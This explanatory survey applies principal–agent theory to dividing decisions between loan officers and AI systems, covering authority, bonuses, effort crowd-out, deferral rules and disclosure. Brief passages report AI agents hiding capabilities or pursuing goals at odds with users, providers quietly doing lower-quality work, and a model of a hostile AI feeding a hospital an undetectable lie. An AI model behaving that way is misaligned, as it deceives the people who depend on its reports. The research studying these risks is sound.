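# How to divide decisions between people and AI systems, and how to reward both

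## What can be designed when people and AI systems decide together?

Many organisations now divide a single decision between a person and an AI system. Software scores job applicants, tax returns and card payments, and an employee follows the score, overrides it or investigates further. The organisation has to decide who makes the final choice, what information each side sees, and what the employee stands to gain or lose. Economists have studied the same problem between people for decades in principal–agent theory. The *principal* is the person or organisation that the decision is for, and sets the rules and rewards. The "agent" is the employee or expert who does the work. Because "agent" now also means software that acts by itself, it is clearer to call the employee or expert the *decision-maker* and the software the *AI agent*.

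A baker applies for a loan from a company that lends to small businesses. An AI system uses her bank records and credit history to estimate a 20% chance that she will default, and a loan officer talks to her about the bakery. The lender is the principal and the officer is the decision-maker.

### Four ways to divide one loan decision

In the simplest design, the AI advises and a person decides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a lender in Zhejiang, China, that has worked this way since mid-2023. The lender's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and at what amount, interest rate and term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour, decides, and writes down the reasons. Officers decided without the AI until 2020, and from 2021 the AI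 decided alone. The company brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, because the AI could no longer compensate for risky borrowers by charging them higher rates. Competition was also pushing the company to serve a wider range of small businesses, where what an officer can learn in conversation presumably matters more.

Alternatively, the AI decides and the officer may override it. Formally, she has nearly the same power as before, but if she is busy, the AI's answer now goes out. Overriding it also takes effort, perhaps a phone call and a written justification. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses a similar arrangement between people, in which a subordinate goes ahead without prior approval and the superior must go to some trouble to stop the project. The superior then intervenes only when the project would cause a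 substantial loss. An officer watching an AI would let small mistakes through for the same reason.

Under *selective automation*, the lender divides cases between the AI and its officers. The AI might approve alone below a 5% risk, refuse alone above 40%, and leave the rest to officers. The split does not have to be based on risk. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender that picks some borrowers at random for verification, which opens their cases to human review. A random split doesn't match cases to skills, but it allows a fair comparison between reviewed and unreviewed loans. It is also not obvious that people should get the hard cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which the algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriters.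 The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage came from riskier or more complex loans.

Finally, an AI agent may act after human approval. It asks the baker for missing documents, drafts the contract and prepares the payment, but no money moves until the officer agrees. If she is off sick, the loan isn't paid, whereas under an override rule it would have been. She also now judges a finished package in which the agent has already made many small choices. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) expect people's work in general to shift towards managing and monitoring AI agents.

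### Prediction and judgement

A risk estimate does not settle what to do about the baker. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguished two ingredients of a decision. *Prediction* uses known information to produce missing information, such as the chance of default. *Judgement*, in their narrow sense, is working out what each action is worth in each situation. Their example is a bank handling a card payment that may be fraudulent. The choice would be easy if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. Because it doesn't, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through, and a fraud score doesn't provide either value.

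Invented numbers for the loan illustrate the difference. Suppose the lender earns 10,000 if the baker repays and loses 50,000 if she defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, lending is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × 10,000 is more than *p* × 50,000, so *p* must be below one sixth, or about 17%. The AI estimates 20%, so the lender should refuse. Now suppose that refusing a customer who would have repaid also costs the lender 5,000 in other business that she takes elsewhere. The cut-off rises to about 23%, so the baker gets her loan even though the AI's estimate is the same.

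Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can exercise judgement, and they treated recent AI as a technology of prediction. Both assumptions are now dated, because an AI agent can draft a table of gains and losses from a description of the business. But the gains and losses are still the lender's, and someone at the lender has to decide whether the table is right.

### Why the officer may not do what the lender wants

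The officer's gains and losses can differ from the lender's, which economists call *differing preferences*. An officer who earns a bonus on every new loan and loses nothing on a default will want to approve the baker at 60% as well as at 20%. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in Zhejiang. Officers added less profit to the AI's recommendations when they shared a hometown with the borrower, or when they had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved.

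She also has *private information*, which means facts about the case that she has and the AI and the lender don't. The baker may have told her that a son is willing to help with the interest, which isn't in the AI's data. Bankers call such facts soft information, and call what is in accounts and credit records hard information. Costello, Down and Mehta point out that the people who collect important inputs to a credit decision may also have preferences that differ from the machine's recommendation. The lender cannot easily get these people's information without also getting their preferences.

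*Moral hazard* is the risk that someone will put in less effort than the principal wants when the principal cannot observe that effort. The officer can end the call after five minutes, copy the AI's recommendation and add a plausible reason, and the file will look ordinary to the lender.

Aghion and Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. In their account, a superior who knows little about a proposal does best to accept it, as long as her interests and the subordinate's are not too far apart, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Overload and urgency both make her more likely to accept it. An officer with sixty files a day and no time to call anyone has formal authority over the baker's loan, but the AI has real authority. The Zhejiang officers did exercise real authority. The AI had recommended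 refusing 60.9% of the approved loans that Chen and colleagues analysed.

### The multitask problem

A lender worried about moral hazard may want to pay for results. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes how this goes wrong when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. It begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Similarly, paying factory workers per piece may raise output but reduce quality or damage the machines.

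Suppose the officer spends attention *t₁* on getting loans out, which the lender can count, and *t₂* on finding out what the paperwork leaves out, which the lender cannot count. Suppose also that her tiredness depends only on the total, *t₁ + t₂*. If the lender pays a bonus *b* for each unit of *t₁*, she can earn more without getting more tired by shifting attention from *t₂* to *t₁*. Any positive bonus, however small, therefore reduces *t₂* to zero. With no bonus, she has no reason to favour either activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without being pushed, and under that assumption a fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good measure of output exists.

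In 2005 a large American bank changed how it paid about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division. It replaced their fixed salary with 80% of that salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula was weighted half on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on speed. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, compared the two groups using more than 30,000 applications. The bonus group made 31% more new loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. Yet the approved borrowers looked no worse on paper, and the number of applications had not grown. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers were ignoring unfavourable soft information. The bank did not assign the groups at random but used an old division between its personnel computer systems, though the groups had looked alike the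 year before.

Besides changing the bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing the work differently, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. An AI that takes over the hard data divides the loan officer's job this way. She keeps the part that is hardest to measure, so by this reasoning her volume bonus should shrink. Default rates provide some evidence of the quality of her work, but only months later, and they depend on the borrower's luck as well as her care.

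### Authority, rewards and information change one another's effects

The four arrangements concern authority. The lender also sets rewards and information, and changing any one of the three usually changes the effects of the other two.

A lender may take authority away from its loan officers without changing how it pays them. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a lender that based its loans on a score calculated from hard information but paid its officers by volume. The score had formal authority over lending, but the officers still controlled the information that went into it. They put applications through the system several times to get them over the cut-off, and loans with more of these trials were more likely to default.

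The Zhejiang lender changed how it rewarded loan officers without changing who had authority over decisions. From July 2024, it explicitly counted the quality of officers' loans, including defaults over the previous twelve months, in their evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that soft information then added more to profits, and that personal ties and pressure to meet targets did less damage. But fatigue did more damage, as did algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when following it would give better results. Because the company introduced the policy on a single date, the study compares results before and after the change, and other changes in the business could account for part of the difference.

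Rewards can also make information less reliable. At the American bank, external credit scores still predicted defaults on loans made by salaried officers, but not on loans made by officers on the bonus. The bank's statistical model had been trained on loans of the usual size and still worked within that range, but the bonus had led to larger loans. A lender that changes its bonus scheme may therefore have to retrain its AI.

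What the officer sees affects how well she uses an override. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which all loan evaluators had the same formal authority, but only some could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu told the university's news service (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that evaluators who saw these factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose better cases in which to disagree, typically those where its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other.

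Information can work as an incentive. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank for very small firms. Committees of loan officers and branch managers there decide on applications, and can pass difficult ones up to a regional manager or send them back for more research. When the committees saw a statistical credit score, the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%. In another arm, committees had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing that they would see the score straight afterwards. Three quarters of the gain in that arm came before anyone had seen the score. The bank did not tie pay to the scores, and it calculated them from facts already in the file, so expecting to see the score must itself have made people work harder. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why, but they suggest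 that committee members may care about looking like good evaluators.

Authority, in turn, affects what information people pass on. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's will withhold information if the superior has the final say, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. For example, a loan officer who expects head office to use any doubts she reports against her client has a reason to leave them out of the file.

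### What differs when one party is an AI

Much of this theory concerns people who dislike effort and fear losses. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that effort is no significant burden to an AI once it is built, and that its makers can program it not to be averse to risk. A bonus would not make such an AI read loan files more closely, or approve more of the reasonable but risky loans that a person might refuse to protect their career.

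In exchange, the lender has to write down what it wants. An officer told to "make good loans" will fill in a great deal from experience, while the AI works towards an objective that someone has defined and put into data, which is hard to get right. The Zhejiang system's objective is expected profit under the interest cap. If that calculation leaves out the baker's later business, the AI will ignore it however much the lender cares about it, and the multitask problem returns even though the AI is neither lazy nor greedy.

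The claim that an AI bears no cost needs a qualification when the lender buys the AI from another company, because that provider pays for the computing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that a provider on a flat subscription gains by doing cheaper, lower-quality work, and that the customer often cannot see which model handled a request. This is another case of moral hazard, this time on the provider's side. They also describe AI agents that pursue goals at odds with the user's or hide what they are able to do, so the assumption that an AI has no cost of effort and no preference about the outcome fits a risk score better than it fits an AI agent.

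Even a simple risk score changes the behaviour of the person using it. If the AI usually has an answer, an officer gains less from finding her own and may look less hard. This is called *effort crowd-out*, and it is central to Athey and colleagues' formal model of whether the person or the AI should have the final say.

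## Who should have the final say, the person or the AI?

The loan officer decides how hard to look into a case after she learns whether she or the AI will decide it. When the lender assigns the final say, it therefore has to consider her effort as well as which of the two makes better decisions. Athey and colleagues built their model around this effect on effort. They adapted the model from Aghion and Tirole, replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI.

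Suppose the lender could handle the baker's application in several ways: a large loan, a small one, a longer term, or a loan secured on her ovens. Some of these would do so much damage that nobody wants to pick one blindly, and doing nothing is worth zero to everyone. The lender's best option is worth *B* to the lender and β*b* to the officer. The officer's best option is worth *b* to her and α*B* to the lender. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how far the two sides' interests agree. If α = 0.8, the lender gets 80% of its best possible result when the officer's best option is chosen.

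At first nobody knows which option is which. The officer chooses an effort *e*, which costs her *g*(*e*), and with probability *e* she learns what every option is worth. The AI learns the same with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and then picks the lender's favourite. Everyone knows *E*. Whoever lacks the final say can still pass on what they have found, and the other side uses it if it has found nothing itself. The payoffs are therefore:

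- Officer decides: the lender gets *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, and the officer gets *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*).
- AI decides: the lender gets *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, and the officer gets *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

The officer adds effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings in. When she has the final say, she stops where *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*, because finding her own favourite is worth *b* to her, minus the *E*β*b* she would have got on average by waiting for the AI. When the AI has the final say, she stops where *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*, because her work counts only if the AI finds nothing. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has the final say, and strictly harder if her interests differ at all from the lender's. Under both arrangements her effort falls as *E* rises, which is effort crowd-out. Later sections describe experiments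 on fact-checking and recruiting that have measured such falls.

### A better AI can leave the lender worse off

Take α = 0.8, β = 0.5, *B* = *b* = 1 and *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so that *g*′(*e*) = *e*. Without an AI, the officer sets *e* = 1, so she always finds her favourite option and the lender gets 0.80.

If the lender adds an AI that finds the answer half the time and lets it decide, the officer's effort drops to 0.5 and the lender gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. If the officer decides, her effort drops only to 0.75 and the lender gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. So the officer should have the final say, but the lender would do better still without the AI. It is sensible for the officer to work less when the AI saves her work, and she ends up slightly better off, at 0.53 instead of 0.50 after subtracting her effort.

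Making the AI somewhat better does not solve the problem. When the AI has the final say, the lender's payoff falls to a low of about 0.69 at *E* = 0.375 and rises above 0.80 again only when *E* is above 0.75. When the person has the final say, the payoff is above 0.80 only when *E* is above 0.8.

These results depend heavily on how hard the officer works without an AI. Suppose she cares less about the outcome, so that *b* = 0.6. Without an AI, she finds her favourite only 60% of the time, and the lender gets 0.48. With the same AI (*E* = 0.5), the lender gets 0.62 if the AI decides and 0.635 if she does. She still cuts her effort by the same proportions as before, but the lender loses less as a result because she was making less effort to begin with.

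| How often the AI finds the answer | *b* = 1, AI decides | *b* = 1, officer decides | *b* = 0.6, AI decides | *b* = 0.6, officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.62 | 0.635 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With this effort cost, *b* affects whether the AI is worth having but not who should decide once the lender has it. In both cases, the officer should decide if *E* is below two thirds, and the AI should decide if it is above. (The 2020 working paper also gives a shortcut formula for costs of this type, by which the AI should always decide. But the formula inverts the ratio of the two effort levels, and the payoffs above give the two-thirds threshold instead.) Before buying an AI, a lender therefore needs to know how well its officers decide without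 one. In this example, an AI with *E* = 0.5 is worth having under human authority only if officers working alone find the answer less than about 87% of the time.

The more closely the two sides agree, the stronger the case for letting the officer decide, because the lender loses less when the officer gets her way. But if *E* is at least as large as α, the AI should always decide, because even a successful search by the officer is then worth no more to the lender than the AI's average result.

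### Four types of AI, two of them deliberately worse

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who has the final say and by whether the principal would want the AI to be better. *Replacement AI* has the final say, and the principal wants it to be as good as possible in order to eventually remove the person. It suits tasks where *E* is already close to 1. *Augmentation AI* leaves the final say with the person, and the principal still benefits from improving the AI. It suits cases where the AI is fairly weak, the person's interests are close to the principal's, and the person's effort barely changes in response to the AI.

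The other two types are stranger. With *unreliable AI*, the AI has the final say, but the principal keeps it less reliable than it could be so that the person stays alert when the AI finds nothing. Writing for Stanford's business school, Katharine Miller (2020) describes this as an AI that makes bad decisions often enough to keep the people working with it alert.

The loan example gives little support for building a deliberately weakened AI. With effort cost *e*²/2, the lender's payoff either rises throughout with *E* or falls first and then rises, so the lender does best with either no AI or the best one it can get. A partly weakened AI would be best only if people kept working alongside a mediocre AI but cut their effort sharply as it improved. That is possible, but a lender would want to measure this before paying for a worse product.

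With *antagonistic AI*, the person keeps the final say, but the principal chooses an AI whose suggestions she dislikes so that she works harder to replace them with something better. Suppose again that *b* = 0.6 and *E* = 0.5, but that the AI's suggestions are worth 0.8 to the lender instead of 1, and nothing to the officer. The officer's effort returns to 0.6, and the lender gets 0.640, slightly more than the 0.635 it got with the unbiased AI. But if the officer gets even a tenth of the value of her best outcome from the AI's suggestions, the lender's payoff drops to 0.628, which is less than it got with the unbiased AI.

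Miller reports a hiring example that Susan Athey used to explain the idea. An AI trained on the past choices of managers who prefer people like themselves will probably copy that preference, and the managers will be content with the AI. If the company pays for better training data and gets an unbiased AI, the managers may start reading every application, because they now have to argue for the candidates they like. Their extra work then goes into favoring people like themselves, which the company wanted to stop. If the company instead lets the AI overrule the managers, they lose motivation.

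### When less effort means worse decisions

Adding the AI hurts the lender in this model mostly because the officer is assumed to choose her effort before she knows whether the AI has found anything. Suppose she sees the AI's result first in the first example, where *b* = 1 and *E* = 0.5. If the AI decides, she does nothing when it has succeeded and works at full effort when it has failed, so the lender gets 0.90 instead of 0.70. If she decides, she still searches a little after the AI succeeds, hoping to find something she likes better, and the lender gets 0.85 instead of 0.725. Both figures are now higher than the 0.80 the lender gets without an AI, and the lender does better when the AI decides than when the officer does.

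The realistic timing depends on the job. The driver of a partly self-driving truck has to watch the road before knowing whether the system will fail, while a loan officer may open a file with the recommendation already in it. However, seeing the AI's output first helps this much only if its failures are visible. If the AI always produces an answer, the officer has to decide how hard to check it without knowing whether it is right.

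Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study AI advice that may be imperfect and that arrives before the decision-maker puts in any effort. She updates her beliefs correctly and can gather more information before acting, which takes effort that depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. They judge the AI by the quality of the final decision, without counting her effort. They prove that AI advice never lowers average decision quality when the unknown is a yes or no, such as whether a borrower will default, however much effort the advice displaces, but that it can when there are three possibilities.

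Their example is a doctor deciding on a treatment. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% of her patients who are severe cases, 1 for the 30% who are mild cases, and −3 for the remaining 60%, whom it would harm. Without an AI, she runs tests, and the average value of her decisions is 0.364. With an AI that identifies every severe case perfectly, she treats the flagged patients, which is worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.30 on average. Among the others, a test can at best reveal a mild case, where treatment is worth only 1. That isn't enough to justify testing, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The average value falls by about 17.6%, to 0.30, even though the AI makes no mistakes. Finding severe cases had been her main reason to test, but the tests had also been finding mild cases.

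Making the advice more informative does not reliably fix this. In Chen, Lin and Huang's model, whenever some AI signal does harm, there is also a way to make the advice steadily more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Making the advice easier to interpret can also lower decision quality, because the doctor then relies on it more. They recommend that organisations record follow-up tests and searches as well as final decisions, because people stop doing the tests.

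*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies output such as code or text instead of choices between options. In its basic model, an AI that reliably gives a fixed amount of help reduces people's effort but still raises output. If the AI sometimes fails, however, making it do more of the work when it succeeds, without making it fail less often, can reduce average output. People put in less effort because they expect more help, so they have too little done when the AI fails. Average output falls when the value of extra work levels off quickly enough that the AI's additional help when it succeeds is worth less than the missing effort when it fails.

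Aouad and colleagues also allow skill to depend on practice. AI may then raise output for people at any given level of skill but lower average output in the long run, because the group as a whole becomes less skilled. They cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding, reading and debugging code. A short trial of an AI tool on experienced staff would miss this loss, because they still have the skills they built without the tool.

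A third assumption is that the officer knows how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who can spend her limited time on doing each project well or on taking on more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output, because she moves the time it saves to other projects. If she overrates the AI, she cuts her effort on each project too much, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. Athey and colleagues reach a different result largely because their officer keeps the saved time for herself, so she can leave the lender worse off even if she knows the AI's exact ability. A lender with a queue of applications may be closer to Qi and Wang's case, provided it gives the officer more files.

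### When the officer knows something the AI does not

Besides effort, another reason to give a person the final say is her private information, such as what the baker told the officer about her son. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, leaves effort out and asks when a decision-maker's private information makes up for the difference between her preferences and the principal's. The principal sees the AI's prediction, then either acts on it or hands the case to the decision-maker, who sees both the prediction and her own information. The decision is a yes or no, each side knows what the other wants, and payments cannot depend on the result.

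In the earlier loan example, with 10,000 to gain and 50,000 to lose, the lender's cut-off was a default risk of about 17%. The officer, who likes making loans, would lend at risks up to 40%, so they disagree about cases between 17% and 40%. Xu's proof implies that handing a case to the officer makes the lender strictly better off only if the officer's information could lower the risk estimate below 17% and could also raise it above 40%.

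Suppose the AI puts the baker's risk at 20%, and a conversation with her will move the officer's estimate to either 5% or 50%. The officer will lend at 5% and refuse at 50%, as the lender would if it had heard the conversation. The estimate falls to 5% two thirds of the time, so handing over the case is worth about 4,670 on average, whereas refusing the baker outright is worth nothing. If the conversation could move the estimate only to 10% or 30%, the officer would lend either way. The lender would then lose 2,000 on average, so it should refuse the loan itself.

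A better-informed officer can even be worse for the lender. Suppose the AI estimates an applicant's risk of default at 45%. An officer who learns nothing more will refuse the loan, which is what the lender wants. If talking to the applicant moves the officer's estimate to either 30% or 60%, with equal chances, she will lend at 30%, and the lender loses 4,000 on average. If she learns enough to move the estimate to either 10% or 80%, the lender gains 2,000. In this example, moderate private information hurts the lender, but only if the lender has to let the officer decide. A lender that can itself refuse the loan is never worse off with a better-informed officer.

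Xu argues against requiring a human decision in every case. Unless the two sides want exactly the same thing or the person's information can settle the matter completely, the principal should act alone for some predictions. Xu applies the argument to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and models the rule as an obligation always to hand over the decision. That is a strict reading, because an officer can oversee a system, and stop it when it malfunctions, without deciding every case. The model also leaves out reasons for human involvement other than the quality of the decision.

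Xu also warns that a more accurate AI can reduce the lender's profit. Suppose that without an AI, every applicant appears to have a 20% risk of default, and the officer's conversations are as informative as in the baker's first case. The lender earns about 4,670 per application by letting her decide. The most accurate AI available then sorts four fifths of applicants into a group with a 10% risk and the rest into a group with a 60% risk. The lender itself refuses the 60% group. In the 10% group, bad news from the conversation raises the officer's estimate only to 31%, below her limit of 40%, so she lends to everyone. Her information no longer affects any decision, and the lender's average profit falls to 3,200 per application.

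A less accurate AI does better. If it groups some risky applicants with the safe ones, raising the lower group's risk to about 14%, bad news again brings the officer to her limit and she refuses. Average profit is then about 4,900. Xu finds that when full accuracy is not best, the principal should generally keep the prediction as accurate as possible on one side and make it less accurate on the other. In this example, the AI's "high risk" prediction stays as reliable as before, while its "low risk" prediction becomes less reliable.

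The lender could instead change the officer's bonus so that she too stops lending at 17%, a simpler remedy that Xu's assumptions rule out. The most accurate AI would then bring in about 5,030 per application before the cost of the bonus, more than any of the other arrangements. Blurring the AI makes sense for a principal that cannot change what the decision-maker wants, but the principal must know the decision-maker's limit and the quality of her information fairly precisely. Xu acknowledges that it is hard to tell a person's bias apart from her private information, and that users who notice a strategically designed algorithm may stop trusting it.

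The officer in this example handles evidence perfectly but wants something different from the lender. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar result for an officer who shares the lender's goals but double-counts evidence. If the AI's score already reflects the baker's overdraft and the officer has also seen the overdraft, she may treat one warning as two. When she and the AI draw on mostly different information, she gains from the AI despite this mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With heavy overlap, she should decide without its advice while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong. In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, it eventually does best alone.

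Athey and colleagues, Xu, and Amin and colleagues all assume that the AI does not work against the principal. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, drop that assumption. In their model, a hospital knows that 40% of patients need a treatment, and lets an AI report how need varies with a new characteristic that splits patients into groups of 60% and 40%. A hostile AI could report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and none of the smaller group do. This agrees with the known total, so the hospital cannot detect the lie and may end up treating only people who do not need it. The hospital can protect itself by limiting how many patients the AI's report can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI may distinguish only a rare group of 1% from everyone else, the AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. But the hospital then gives up most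 of what an honest AI could have told it about the other 99%.

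## Which cases should the AI decide alone, and what should people be shown?

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases and people decide others. A lender that uses this selective automation has to choose which applications the AI decides alone, and how much of the AI's estimate to show the officer who decides the rest. Both choices depend on how people use the estimate, which is hard to predict.

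### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call the first choice *learning to defer*. An algorithm learns from past cases both to make predictions and to recognise which cases to pass to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, showed that dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm could produce fewer errors than giving them all to either one. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%, but dividing the photographs between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and far more than its average on a small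 group that could go to doctors instead. Automating the easy photographs also freed the doctors' time, so that several of them could look at each hard one. Raghu and colleagues rank cases by the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's, and automate the cases with the largest difference first. The algorithm's own confidence is not enough for this ranking, because a case that is hard for the algorithm may be even harder for a doctor.

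Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. One predicts the answer, and the other decides whether to use that prediction or ask the expert. Ideally, a case goes to the expert whenever she is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. Mozannar and Sontag show that training the predictor first and comparing the two sides' confidence afterwards is simpler but can fail. If the model is too simple to fit every type of case, it can lose accuracy on some types by fitting others that the expert already gets right. A model trained alongside the deferral rule can leave those cases to the expert and specialise in the rest.

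These methods assign each case entirely to the person or the AI, which can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the expert and the machine know different things about a case. Each alone is right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases between them improves accuracy, but a predictor that combined their information would do better.

The methods also assume that a person's accuracy on one case doesn't depend on what the AI does with the others. Researchers often collect answers from people and from the AI separately, then simulate a division of work between them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tests whether clinicians who are told that the AI has withheld a prediction behave as if there were no AI. Withholding predictions that might mislead them reduced the harm from following wrong advice, but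 it led clinicians to miss more conditions.

### Measuring how people respond

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure people's response to AI assessments directly. Suppose someone has to classify statements as true or false, and an AI gives each one a calibrated assessment *x*, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. It doesn't distinguish between people who search the web, copy the AI, ignore it or misunderstand the number.

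An AI deciding alone would answer "true" when *x* is above one half and "false" when it is below, so it would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The organisation should therefore automate a case when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise give it to a person. For example, if people who see an assessment of 0.9 are right only 85% of the time, they are spoiling more of the AI's correct answers than they are repairing wrong ones.

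A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. *V*(*x*) would then never fall below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), and the only reason to automate would be to save her time. Selective automation can therefore improve accuracy only because people sometimes weigh the evidence incorrectly.

The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which suits fact-checking better than lending, but a lender can apply it by measuring results in money. With the earlier figures of 10,000 gained on a good loan and 50,000 lost on a bad one, automatic approval at a 2% risk of default earns 8,800 on average, and an officer would have to beat that. At the baker's 20% risk, the AI would refuse and earn nothing, so the officer should have the case if her decisions earn more than her time costs. The lender's version of *V* would be harder to measure,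 because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### When to show people less

The organisation could show people the AI's exact assessment, a rough category or nothing. To compare these options, Agarwal and colleagues assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that a message conveys. A message covering equal numbers of statements rated 0.5 and 0.9 should then have the same effect as an assessment of 0.7. Under this assumption, the organisation can use *V* and the spread of the AI's assessments to predict the result of any truthful way of informing people. It can estimate *V* from decisions people made while seeing the exact assessments, so it doesn't need to try every alternative.

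Full disclosure is best when *V* is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. In the fact-checking experiment described below, the estimated accuracy was 73% at an assessment of 0.24 and 79% at 0.81. If there were equal numbers of statements at the two assessments, and people saw the assessment for each statement, they would be right 76% of the time. If the organisation merged the two groups and told people only that about 53% of the statements were true, accuracy would fall to about 63%. Merging replaces the average of the two accuracies with the accuracy at the average assessment, which is never higher when the curve is convex.

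Partial disclosure can be best if the curve bends the other way. Suppose people work hard when the AI's assessment is 0.5 and are right 80% of the time, but at 0.3 or 0.7 they just copy the AI and are right 70% of the time. The organisation could then group equal numbers of 0.3s and 0.7s and truthfully tell people that half of the statements in the group are true. People would go back to checking, and accuracy would rise to 80%. When seeing the AI's assessments greatly reduces people's effort, it can therefore be best to hide moderate assessments and disclose extreme ones. If people instead under-respond most when the AI is nearly certain, it can be better to merge the extreme assessments at each end and disclose the moderate ones.

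This has an advantage over the deliberately less reliable AI of the previous section, because the organisation can still use the AI's full accuracy on the cases it automates and blur only what people see.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue for showing people a few categories with carefully chosen boundaries. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024), in *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, had registered a randomised experiment of this with loan underwriters. People made better decisions when they saw two categories, which amount to a recommendation to approve or refuse, than when they saw the AI's exact estimate. But they had no information that the AI lacked, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that automation would have done better still. The result therefore matters mainly to lenders that have to keep a person in charge.

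In the fact-checking data, two categories would also work best if the goal were to make people agree with the AI as often as possible, with the dividing line at about 0.52. That goal makes sense only when people have nothing to add.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to match the US adult population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person judged 30 statements drawn at random from a database of almost 42,000, which other researchers had built from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. About 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, participants saw the AI's assessment and a link to a Google search, and used a slider to give their own estimate of the probability that it was true. They then learned the correct answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification,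 plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then calibrated these probabilities against the labels and told participants that the assessments were calibrated.

People were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. When the AI's assessment was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI alone. The best plan was therefore to send people the statements the AI assessed at between 0.33 and 0.69 and automate the rest.

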